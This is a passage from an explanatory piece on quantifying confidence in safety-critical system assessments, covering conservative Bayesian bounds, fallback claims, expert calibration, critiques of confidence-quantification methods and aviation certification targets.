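If a reviewer of the shutdown system notices that the specification omits calibration, she has found a defeater. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers must deal with it, for instance by correcting the specification and repeating the proof. They cannot just lower their confidence from 90 to 85 per cent and leave the gap.

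Once an argument has passed these tests, Bloomfield and Rushby work upwards from the evidence. The rule for combining confidence at each step depends on how the smaller claims support the larger one. The next table applies each rule to two claims in which reviewers have 95 and 90 per cent confidence.

| How the smaller claims are related | Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each addresses the whole claim in a different way | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
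| Partitioned: each covers separate hazards or conditions | Average the confidences, weighted by importance | 92.5% with equal weights |
| Contained: one removes only doubts that the other also removes | Take the higher confidence | 95% |
| Cumulative: the larger claim needs both | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts if the claims may be linked | 85.5% or 85% |

The combined doubt ranges from 0.5 to 15 per cent, a factor of 30, even though the two starting figures stay the same. Deciding how the claims are related can therefore matter more than refining the confidence in each. If reviewers don't know how they are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several possibilities and investigating further if the results differ significantly.

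The figures in the top row come from their own example, in which testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code and automated code analysis gives 90 per cent. They also require confidence in a side claim that the two methods are different and independent enough. If this is 90 per cent, they multiply it by the methods' combined 99.5 per cent and get about 89.5 per cent.

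That seems too harsh, because it is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone. If testing would still justify 95 per cent confidence when the side claim is false, overall confidence is 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

### Do fallback claims excuse weak arguments?

Bloomfield and Rushby require both parts of a diverse argument to be sound before anyone accepts the larger claim, so a reader who dislikes one part cannot just use the other. A chain seems to break this rule because it limits the risk if any one of its claims is true.

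However, the rule applies to the parts of an argument for a single claim, and each claim in a chain has its own argument. Reviewers can require each of these arguments to be sound and to answer every defeater. They could not then accept a proof with a known gap just because the tests provide a fallback.

Fallback claims address the doubt that remains after a safety argument has been reviewed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that even an indefeasible argument does not give certainty. Reviewers can miss a defeater, as the physicists behind the 1999 assurance about colliders did. A fallback claim limits the risk from a missed defeater, as long as that defeater does not also undermine the fallback claim.

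The two approaches are still in some tension, because reviewers who have just accepted an argument as indefeasible must then judge the fallback claim as if that argument were wrong. Their record of defeaters could help them do this. For each objection to the proof that the engineers answered, reviewers can ask whether it would also have undermined the tests if it had been correct. If most of the objections would have, a conditional confidence of 30 per cent is easier to defend than one of 90 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since the defeaters that reviewers miss may be quite unlike the ones they find.

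## What accident-free operation adds

Suppose the regulator lets the shutdown system go into service, and it trips the reactor correctly on every demand for several years. A system that fails every time could not have this record, so an outer bound of 1 is no longer believable. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the record with the few beliefs the assessor could justify beforehand, and gives a smaller upper bound on the chance of failure at the next demand.

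### Updating the least favourable beliefs

Bayes' rule determines how a record should change beliefs about the pfd. The assessor multiplies the probability of each possible pfd by the chance that a system with that pfd would have produced the record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the demands are independent, a system with a pfd of q has probability (1 − q)ⁿ of handling n demands without a failure.

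In ordinary Bayesian inference, she would start from one complete distribution, called the prior. In the conservative version, she works with a whole set of priors:

1. She states only what she can defend, for example 80 per cent confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.
2. She considers every prior that fits this statement.
3. She updates each prior on the n demands and works out the expected pfd.
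4. She takes the highest result as her bound.

Nobody could check infinitely many priors one by one, but in 2011 Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst one has just two points. It puts all the confidence p₁ at the claimed bound q₁ and all the doubt at a single higher pfd, z. The bound is then:

B = [p₁q₁(1 − q₁)ⁿ + (1 − p₁)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [p₁(1 − q₁)ⁿ + (1 − p₁)(1 − z)ⁿ]

The assessor chooses the z that makes B as large as possible. Before the first demand, the worst z is 1, and the formula reduces to the two-term bound.

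She can't leave z at 1 once the system has worked, because a single success would then remove all her doubt and the bound would drop from 0.2 to 10⁻⁵. That would be far too optimistic, because a system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing the same test. She therefore has to find the worst z again after every demand.

### Where the figure of 1,000 demands comes from

Bishop and colleagues (2024) use the same claim of 10⁻⁵ with 80 per cent confidence. They report that the system must complete 1,000 demands without an accident before the bound falls to 10⁻⁴. The next table gives results for different values of z after those 1,000 demands.

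| pfd if the claim is false (z) | Chance of handling 1,000 demands | Expected pfd afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | practically 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 0.004% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 33% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

A system with a pfd of 10⁻² would be dangerous, but it would almost certainly have failed by now. One with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ could easily have this record but would add little risk. The worst case is in between, at a pfd slightly above 10⁻³.

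The worst z after n demands is close to 1/n, and a system with that pfd has about a 37 per cent chance of handling n demands without failure. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the claim is false, the doubt therefore adds roughly (20/80) × 0.37/n, or 0.092/n, to the claimed 10⁻⁵. The total falls to 10⁻⁴ after about 1,000 demands by this approximation, or about 940 by the full formula.

As long as the doubt accounts for most of the bound, ten times as many demands without a failure lower the bound about tenfold. But it never falls below 10⁻⁵, because the least favourable prior puts all of the 80 per cent at that value. An assessor who thinks the system may have no faults can get a lower bound. In the 2011 example with 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005, the bound after 1,000 demands without a failure is 0.000504. An initial 90 per cent belief that the system is perfect lowers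 this to 0.000032, although it made almost no difference before operation.

### How long a fallback claim helps

Suppose the assessor can also show that the pfd is at most 10⁻² even if the claim of 10⁻⁵ is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, she treats this fallback claim as certain, so z can't be higher than 10⁻².

| Demands without a failure | Worst z with no fallback claim | Bound with no fallback claim | Bound with a fallback claim of 10⁻² |
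|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.056 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.0080 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.00085 | 0.00085 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.000094 | 0.000094 |

The fallback claim lowers the initial bound a hundredfold. After about 100 demands, it adds nothing, because the record has made any pfd above 10⁻² so implausible that the worst z is already below 10⁻². Strigini said of a backup claim in his 2025 talk that "after a while, it stops helping".

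Without the fallback claim, the system would need about 42 successful demands to bring the bound down to 0.002. The operating record can replace the fallback claim, but building that record exposes people to the risk.

The length of this period depends on how often the system has to act. At ten demands a year, one plant takes ten years to reach 100 demands, so its fallback claim is useful for a quarter of a forty-year life. A thousand plants with the same system would together reach 100 demands in less than four days.

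The hundredfold improvement applies only to a single demand. Over the first 100 demands, the worst-case chance of at least one failure falls only from about 20 to 13 per cent, and over the first 1,000 it stays at about 21 per cent. If the primary claim is false and the pfd is 10⁻², the system will probably fail within a few hundred demands. The fallback claim mainly gives the engineers time, which helps if they use it to look for near misses and correct the design.

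### Updating a whole chain

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* derives the least favourable prior for a chain with any number of ranges. After n demands without a failure, there is again one worst pfd, z. The prior puts each range's probability at the point in that range closest to z, which is the top of a range below z, the bottom of a range above z, and z itself in the range that contains it.

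For the next demand, z works out as:

z = (1 + nB)/(n + 1)

B and z depend on each other, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the two agree. This took few repetitions in every case checked in the paper.

The next table applies the method to the shutdown system's three claims, with 90 per cent cumulative confidence in 10⁻⁷, 99 per cent in 10⁻⁴ and 99.9 per cent in 10⁻².

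| Demands without a failure | Bound with the primary claim only | Bound with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The chain keeps some advantage until about 10,000 demands. A fallback claim stops helping when the number of demands reaches roughly one divided by its bound, which is about 100 for the claim of 10⁻² and 10,000 for the claim of 10⁻⁴. The weaker claim helps most over the first few demands, and the stronger one helps more as the record grows.

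Fallback claims matter again if the system fails. The paper shows that with only one claim and an outer bound of 1, a single failure leaves no guarantee that the system will ever work again, however many successes come before or after it. This is because the least favourable prior places all of the assessor's confidence in the claim at a pfd of exactly zero. A system with a pfd of zero can't fail, so the failure rules out that part of the prior and leaves only the doubt. With at least one fallback claim, further successes can rebuild some confidence, but in a chain of two claims, the bound after a failure can never fall below that of the fallback claim.

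After engineers find and fix the fault, they can keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that this is more conservative than starting the count again from zero.

Conservative assumptions can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands an assessor needs. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor wants 99 per cent probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. If she starts from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If she states only the probabilities that this prior gives to three pfd ranges, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, she needs 46,861. The uniform prior requires fewer demands because it adds details that she may have no evidence for.

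### "At least" and "exactly"

An assessor who reports 80 per cent confidence might mean exactly 80 per cent or at least 80 per cent. Both readings give the same bound for a single claim. They also give the same bound for a chain of claims before the first demand, but the bounds can differ later.

Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent confident in a claim of 10⁻⁵ and 90 per cent confident in a fallback claim of 10⁻². If she means exactly 90 per cent, 10 per cent of her prior is on pfds above 10⁻². A record of 1,000 successes almost eliminates that part, so half of her doubt disappears and the bound is 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. If she had been certain of the fallback claim, all of her doubt could have been at 1.1 × 10⁻³, where much of it would survive the same record, and the bound would be 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. Less confidence in the fallback claim would therefore give her a better result, which makes no sense.

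If she means at least 90 per cent, the problem goes away. The least favourable prior can then move the remaining 10 per cent down to 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the bound is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ in both cases. This is the natural reading for a chain, since Bishop and colleagues describe the confidence in a claim as a minimum. An assessor can leave out a fallback claim once the worst z has fallen below its bound. The paper on several ranges treats each probability in its formulas as exact, and suggests replacing these exact values with upper and lower limits in future work.

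### A worst case for the wrong question

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. After 1,000 successful demands, the assessor with the claim of 10⁻⁵ might ask how confident she can be that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The worst case is now a system that only just misses this target, because it is more likely than any other system that misses the target to have handled all 1,000 demands successfully. With her doubt placed just above 10⁻⁴, her confidence is about 81 per cent.

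If she reused the prior from the previous question, with her doubt at 1.1 × 10⁻³, she would get 92 per cent. The opposite mistake is just as bad, since a prior with the doubt at 10⁻⁴ gives an expected pfd of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the correct bound.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, warns that any error from using the wrong prior always favours the system. By definition, the correct prior for a question gives the worst answer to it, so any other prior that fits the same beliefs gives an answer that is equal or better. An assessor can therefore be too optimistic even though every step of her calculation uses a "worst case".

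The same 1,000 demands lower the bound on the expected pfd about 2,000-fold but raise her guaranteed confidence in 10⁻⁴ only from 80 to 81 per cent.

### Growing a fleet step by step

Companies often start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast a company can expand without exceeding an agreed risk. They use the probability of no accident over a stated amount of future operation, which they find more useful for such decisions than an estimate of the pfd.

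In their simplest model, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. This could be plausible for a self-driving truck in a mine, which might have a simple safety monitor that brakes when it detects an obstacle. The guaranteed probability of further safe operation then depends only on that belief and on the ratio of future to past operation. For a 95 per cent chance of no accident, the assessor needs:

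| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

With 92 per cent initial confidence, a fleet of fixed size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten, which brings its total operation to six times what it was. If the fleet instead grows at a constant rate, its total operation increases with the square of time. Reaching six times the total then takes only about 2.45 times as long, so one safe year supports about another 1.45 years.

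A sudden increase in production shortens this period. In one example, five trucks run safely for 24 months, which is 120 vehicle-months and supports another 600. Five trucks would take ten years to accumulate those 600, but a fleet growing by ten trucks a month would take about ten months. If the factory adds three trucks a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the shortest period is 15.4 months. A regulator who needs a year to react to bad news might therefore insist on the slower start.

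If the system has no dangerous faults, it will never cause an accident. The total risk therefore can't exceed the initial 8 per cent doubt that the system is free of such faults, even if the company accepts a 5 per cent risk at each of any number of steps.

The model can't justify the first step, because there is no operating record yet and five times zero is zero, but a fallback claim could. If the assessor is sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻² even if the system has faults, the first 97 demands have a 95 per cent chance of passing without an accident. The record of those demands can then support the next step.

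Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to believe that consumer cars on public roads are perfect, so their example uses 80 per cent confidence in at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. With a target of a 90 per cent chance of no accident during testing, this allows three times as much future operation as past operation. One test car runs for a month, then three cars, then nine, and the resulting 13 accident-free vehicle-months support another 4.3 months with nine cars. The calculation ignores the risk from an accident rate within the claimed limit, which works only for about the first 100 vehicle-months because such a rate would add noticeably to the risk after that.

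In this model, one accident would destroy all confidence in the car's safety. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no accidents. But a large fleet will eventually have some even if it meets its safety target, and the method can't yet be used to distinguish accidents due to chance from those due to a bad design.

### When the record stops applying

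All these calculations assume that future demands will be like past ones. A summer of safe driving is weak evidence about winter, and a single test car can't cover every region where the fleet will run. If the shutdown system had handled only slow temperature rises for years, we would still know little about how it would respond to a sudden leak that leaves the sensors dry.

The demands must also be independent, or nearly so. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare, but the paper on several ranges cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which small departures from independence significantly changed conservative results. An assessor who relies on a long record should therefore test how much her bound depends on this assumption.

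The record may lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to let a vehicle carry out a planned move. The monitor can fail by stopping a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one, and some logs record only that a failure occurred. The paper finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor succeeded or failed. If the vehicle brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

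Changes to the system weaken the evidence too, because an update can introduce new faults. In the 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, the mileage needed depends on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. With only 10 per cent initial confidence, the assessor would need 476 million miles. A RAND Corporation study that gave no credit for prior beliefs put the figure at 275 million.

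Suppose the company updates the software after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, she can count all the old miles. If she is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original version did, because her only belief about the new version's safety is that it is probably no worse than the old one's.

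Past some point, each additional safe mile driven by the old version increases the testing that the new version needs. In the least favourable case, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is not, and a very long safe record for the old version makes this case more likely.

Companies can't fill this gap by showing that human drivers are taking over less often. According to the study, even if most updates improve a car, the latest one may not have, and the trend won't show this until the next failure.

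## Where the probabilities come from

The confidence levels in the shutdown system's chain are invented. A real assessor needs to know how often accepted safety claims prove wrong, and how dangerous the systems are when that happens. In their 2024 talk, Bishop and colleagues wanted regulators to learn this from past claims, separately "for each kind of system and of claim". They found hardly any technical work on how to account for doubt about whether a claim is true, and the available records are not well suited to estimating how often claims fail or how dangerous the failures are.

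### Counting claims that proved wrong

Aviation has the most obvious record of failed safety claims. When a regulator finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft it has already approved, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the affected aircraft. Bishop and colleagues cite these directives as evidence that such claims sometimes fail. They also cite a 1996 study by Shooman of how often problems occur in avionics software, and a 2015 statistical analysis of nuclear incidents and accidents by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, but they don't derive a rate of false claims from any of these sources. In June 2025 Strigini announced a future report analysing the directives.

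A count of accidents is evidence about engineers' claims only when someone compares the two. Suppose the safety cases of 100 reactors each predict at most one severe accident in 100,000 years, and each reactor runs for 40 years. If the predictions are right, the expected number of accidents across all the reactors is at most 0.04. One accident would therefore be good evidence that at least one prediction was wrong, but it would not show how many were.

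Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Two of the Shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, or about one in 68. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of nearly 1,500, and the engineers were roughly right. This example shows how wrong a claim can be, but not how often claims are that wrong, since people remember it because the managers' figure was so far off.

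Directives outnumber disasters but are harder to interpret. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics avionics safety real or illusory* (2000) describes an order to check Boeing 767s for chafed wiring in the conduits inside their fuel tanks. The order nearly repeated inspections that the US Federal Aviation Administration had required two years earlier, so an analyst would have to decide whether to count one flaw or two.

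We also can't tell from the order how likely the wiring was to cause an accident on any one flight. Suppose reviewers find that the shutdown computer mishandles a rare combination of inputs, and the regulator orders every plant to correct the software. If one demand in 10,000 produces that combination, the claimed pfd of 10⁻⁶ was far too low. If only one in 100 million does, the claim may well have been true. The order could look the same in both cases. After the plants correct the software, nobody will find out how often the old version would have failed.

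Treating every directive as a false claim therefore overstates how often claims are false. But false claims can also go unnoticed. If engineers claim an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the real figure is 10⁻⁵, the fleet still has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 flights without an accident.

### Choosing what to compare

Even with a perfect record of which past claims proved false, the assessor would still have to decide which past systems resemble hers. Statisticians call the group she chooses the reference class.

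Suppose a regulator has accepted 200 claims and later found 20 of them false, which suggests a doubt of 10 per cent. Forty of the 200 relied on a mathematical proof of the software, as the shutdown system's claim does, and only one of those forty was false. This suggests a doubt of 2.5 per cent for the shutdown system's claim, which would reduce the two-term bound to a quarter of what it was.

The smaller class is more relevant but contains much less evidence. With one false claim in 40, the true rate could be as high as about 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the assessor can't rule out that claims about proved software are as likely to be false as claims about other software. If she narrows the class further, to proved shutdown systems by the same company, she may have no past cases.

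A regulator who wanted to be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one claim in 100 is false would need about 300 comparable claims, all of them true. There are too few new reactor designs and airliner types to provide that many, and a set that went back far enough to include 300 would mix old engineering methods with new ones.

In 2014 Littlewood, Strigini and others proposed an experiment that could supply some of the missing data. It would test a theory that starts from confidence that software has no faults and predicts how long it will run without failing. The theory requires the same two kinds of number as a chain of fallback claims.

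### What an expert's 99 per cent is worth

Without a usable record, the assessor has to rely on expert judgement. Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that even physicists were overconfident about their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

Physicists had good conditions for learning from their errors. They published a value with a margin of error, other teams repeated the measurement, and better instruments eventually showed who had been right. Safety assessors seldom get this feedback, because nobody can directly measure a pfd of 10⁻⁷, so their stated confidences are probably not much better calibrated than the physicists' were. Confidence is well calibrated if claims held with 99 per cent confidence turn out true about 99 times in 100. The physicists' error rate can't be used as a correction factor for engineers, however, because a margin of error on a measurement is a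 different kind of judgement from confidence in a safety case.

Overconfidence causes a larger error in a chain of claims than in a single claim. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident in the primary claim, and 99 per cent confident that the fallback claim holds if the primary claim fails. She then puts the chance that both fail at one in 10,000. If claims she rates this highly are true only 90 per cent of the time, the chance is actually one in 100. She has underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten for each claim and by a factor of 100 for the whole chain.

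Experts also disagree with one another. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon re-examined the panel of 12 specialists that Bloomfield and colleagues had asked about a nuclear safety function. Even without the three doubters, the average failure probabilities implied by the experts' answers appear to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A company that consulted only one of them could have received a very different estimate depending on which expert it chose.

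Confidence from tests also involves judgement. The roughly 4,600 failure-free tests that support a pfd below 10⁻³ leave a doubt of only 0.01 if the assumptions behind them are certain. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate that the doubt doubles to about 0.02 if the assessor is 99 per cent confident in those assumptions. More tests will not then reduce it below 0.01.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) deals with the same problem for a machine-learning component that detects cones. In tests, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Because the sample is large, the standard formula leaves an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The method then adds uncertainty in case the test data were poor. Someone has to judge how much to add, because it can't be determined from the counts.

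### Testing the methods that calculate confidence

An assessor could ask an expert for many narrower estimates and combine them, instead of asking for one overall figure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve methods of doing this. Five use Bayesian belief networks, one takes weighted averages, and six use Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which let an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false.

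Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, asked whether the methods' results were good enough to help decide if a critical system should enter service. They began with the evidence that each method's inventors had offered. This was mostly a worked example with a plausible answer, and only two of the methods had been assessed empirically.

One assessment of the method was an experiment with 31 master's students, who judged how strongly various premises supported a conclusion. Their judgements typically differed from the method's results by about one step on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same case twice, the answers differed by almost as much. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to set up the method and to assess it. The other assessment was a survey of 21 safety experts who watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed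 that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate and eight were neutral, but nobody had shown that the experts could judge whether it would.

Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce each method's worked example and change it slightly. They kept the inventors' own weights and rules where they could, which guarded against the objection that they had misused the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit this kind of test.

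The next table gives three of the changes. The first two are for a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, and the third is for a Bayesian network.

| Change to the example | Support for the safety claim before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence on one of 21 hazards turns out to be very weak | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The assessor then describes 19 of the hazards as a single hazard | 0.77 | 0.08 |
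| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 85% to 0.1% | 89% | 86% |

In the first row, the method rates the argument as acceptable even though one of the 21 hazards lacks good evidence, because the evidence for the other 20 is good. An engineer who relied on this result might not investigate the problem. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. In the second row, the argument becomes unacceptable when only the description changes and the system and the evidence stay the same. The third row implies that someone who completely distrusts the search for hazards should still be 86 per cent confident that the system is safe.

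Another method rates a list of hazards partly by whether there is information on the competence of the people who produced it. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. That history counts as information on their competence, so their list gets a high rating.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that nobody had a trustworthy source for the figures the methods need, and that few of the inventors explained how to use the result. If a method gives 80 per cent confidence, a regulator still doesn't know whether that is enough. They did not dispute the underlying probability theory, but concluded that, without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy, there is "no plausible justification" for using these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. Researchers could look for that evidence by checking whether different assessors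 get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

The chain formula avoids some of these problems. If the assessor loses all confidence in a fallback claim, the bound rises to what it would be without that claim, so strong evidence for other claims can't hide the loss. The formula also gives an expected pfd, which a regulator can compare directly with a target. But the assessor can enter any confidences, including those of the two incompetent engineers, so the objection about trustworthy figures still applies in full.

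### Numbers for comparing options

Graydon and Holloway considered some possible replies. One was that a method might be accurate in most cases despite a few odd results, but they wanted studies showing this. Another was that assessors have to use a number because they have nothing better. They answered that a number no more reliable than a verbal judgement could be riskier, since readers tend to trust its apparent precision.

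A more modest defence is that rough numbers can show where to do more work, even if they can't show whether a system is safe enough. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) varies the initial confidences in a safety case and looks at ratios between the results instead of the results themselves. The paper doesn't mention Graydon and Holloway, but it responds to similar complaints about unreliable experts and false precision.

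In one of their examples, two pieces of evidence support the claim that an algorithm is correct. Nobody has fully reviewed the formal proof, so confidence in it is only 50 per cent, but a correct proof would support the claim completely. Confidence in the test results is 90 per cent, but tests can cover only a small part of what the algorithm might do, so they would give the claim only 17 per cent support. If the claim has no other support, the combined confidence is:

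1 − (1 − 0.5 × 1)(1 − 0.9 × 0.17) ≈ 0.58

A review that raised confidence in the proof to 90 per cent would raise the 0.58 to about 0.92, while making the test results certain would raise it only to about 0.59. Time is clearly better spent on the proof, even if the 17 per cent should have been 40. The 0.58 is much less secure than that conclusion, because the same correction would change it to 0.68.

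Hobbs and colleagues extended this kind of sensitivity analysis after engineers found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The safety case had already been issued, and the discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, across many branches of the argument. A safety case is normally drawn as a tree, which doesn't show such links between branches.

They therefore recorded who had produced and approved each piece of evidence, when, and with what equipment. They tried this on a realistic but artificial safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. Their program detected that an approver had signed off a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. It then reduced confidence in everything else she had approved, and confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68 per cent.

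Two decimal places are hard to justify here, and "about two thirds" would be enough. The important finding for the engineers is that one person approved almost all the verification reports. They could have learned this by counting signatures, but the calculation also shows that the safety case depends heavily on those reports. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real project.

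The same check would be useful for a chain. Suppose the engineers label the evidence for each of the shutdown system's three claims with the documents it relies on, and find that both the proof and the simulated tests used one specification. If that specification were wrong, only the claim of 10⁻² would remain, supported by the trials on the installed equipment. With 90 per cent confidence in that claim, the bound would be about 0.11, compared with 0.0011 for the full chain. The engineers would know that the specification deserves another review, even if they couldn't say how likely it is to be wrong.

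Strigini also favors writing the numbers down because a formal argument can show that a claim is outlandish, and that the engineers could support a similar but more modest claim if they found a particular piece of evidence. In the 1980s, Littlewood began asking how Airbus had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight into a claimed fact, a question one can ask without having a better figure to offer.

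### What practitioners do

Practitioners mostly don't use these calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments about properties such as security. Their most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The obstacles they mentioned to assessing confidence were the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

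Diemert and colleagues recruited the participants from their own professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how common each method is across industry. The practitioners' preference for peer review also doesn't show that it gives better answers. Other possible measures are whether two reviewers reach the same verdict on a safety case and whether the systems they approve have fewer accidents.

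Bishop and colleagues suggest a psychological reason for avoiding the numbers. People may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but they are uneasy about being unsure of that probability. A regulator who admits to a 10 per cent doubt may have to defend what sounds like gambling with people's lives.

### Which number decides the result

Since all the inputs are uncertain, an assessor should find out which ones matter before improving them. For the chain with a primary claim of 10⁻⁷ and a fallback claim of 10⁻⁴, the starting values are a 10 per cent doubt about the primary claim, a 10 per cent doubt about the fallback claim if the primary one is false, and an outer bound of 1. These give a bound of about 0.010 on the chance of failure at the next demand. The next table varies one number at a time, over ranges that seem plausible for the shutdown system.

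| Number | Range | Bound at the low end | Bound at the high end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary claim | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.010 | Less than 0.01% |
| Doubt about the primary claim | 2% to 20% | 0.0020 | 0.020 | 10 times |
| Fallback claim | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 0.010 | 0.010 | About 1% |
| Doubt about the fallback claim if the primary one is false | 10% to 70% | 0.010 | 0.070 | 7 times |
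| Outer bound | 0.01 to 1 | 0.00011 | 0.010 | 92 times |

The two claimed bounds barely affect the result. Nearly all of it is the product of the two doubts and the outer bound, so a tenfold change in any of these three changes the result about tenfold. The outer bound matters most here because its range is the widest. If the doubt about the primary claim could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 per cent, that doubt would matter more. The result is about 0.00002 when all three are at their most favourable and 0.14 when all three are at their least favourable.

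The engineers can tighten the outer bound without waiting for historical data. If the installed equipment passes 459 realistic trials, they can be 99 per cent confident that its pfd is below 10⁻². Allowing for the other 1 per cent, the result falls from 0.010 to about 0.0002. The trials must still be trustworthy if both claims in the chain are false, so the engineers cannot choose the test conditions from the same specification.

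After about 100 successful demands in service, it no longer matters whether the outer bound was 0.01 or 1, and the two doubts become more important. A record of past false claims could help estimate the doubt about the primary claim. The doubt about the fallback claim is harder to estimate, because only cases in which the primary claim proved false are relevant. To be 95 per cent sure that this doubt is below 10 per cent, a regulator would need 29 such cases, with the fallback claim holding in all of them. If one accepted primary claim in ten is false, finding those 29 would take about 290 safety cases, each with a fallback claim already on file.

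## How civil aircraft are certified

Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve airliners without asking for a chain of fallback claims. In this approach, called single-claim certification, the manufacturer shows that its design meets the rules, and the regulator then treats the safety claim as true without estimating the chance that it is false. Airliners are very safe under this system. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) put the typical annual death toll in the United States at 35,000 for road accidents and zero for airplane crashes. (He presumably meant airliners, since small private planes crash every year.) Anyone who wants regulators to quantify their doubt has to explain why the current approach has worked so well.

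### Where the target of 10⁻⁹ comes from

The main US rule on aircraft systems, section 25.1309, requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for manufacturers, a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the whole operating life of all airplanes of that type. Manufacturers who calculate a probability should aim for about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

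The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition comes from old accident records. According to the European regulator's guidance, airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour from all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airplane has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

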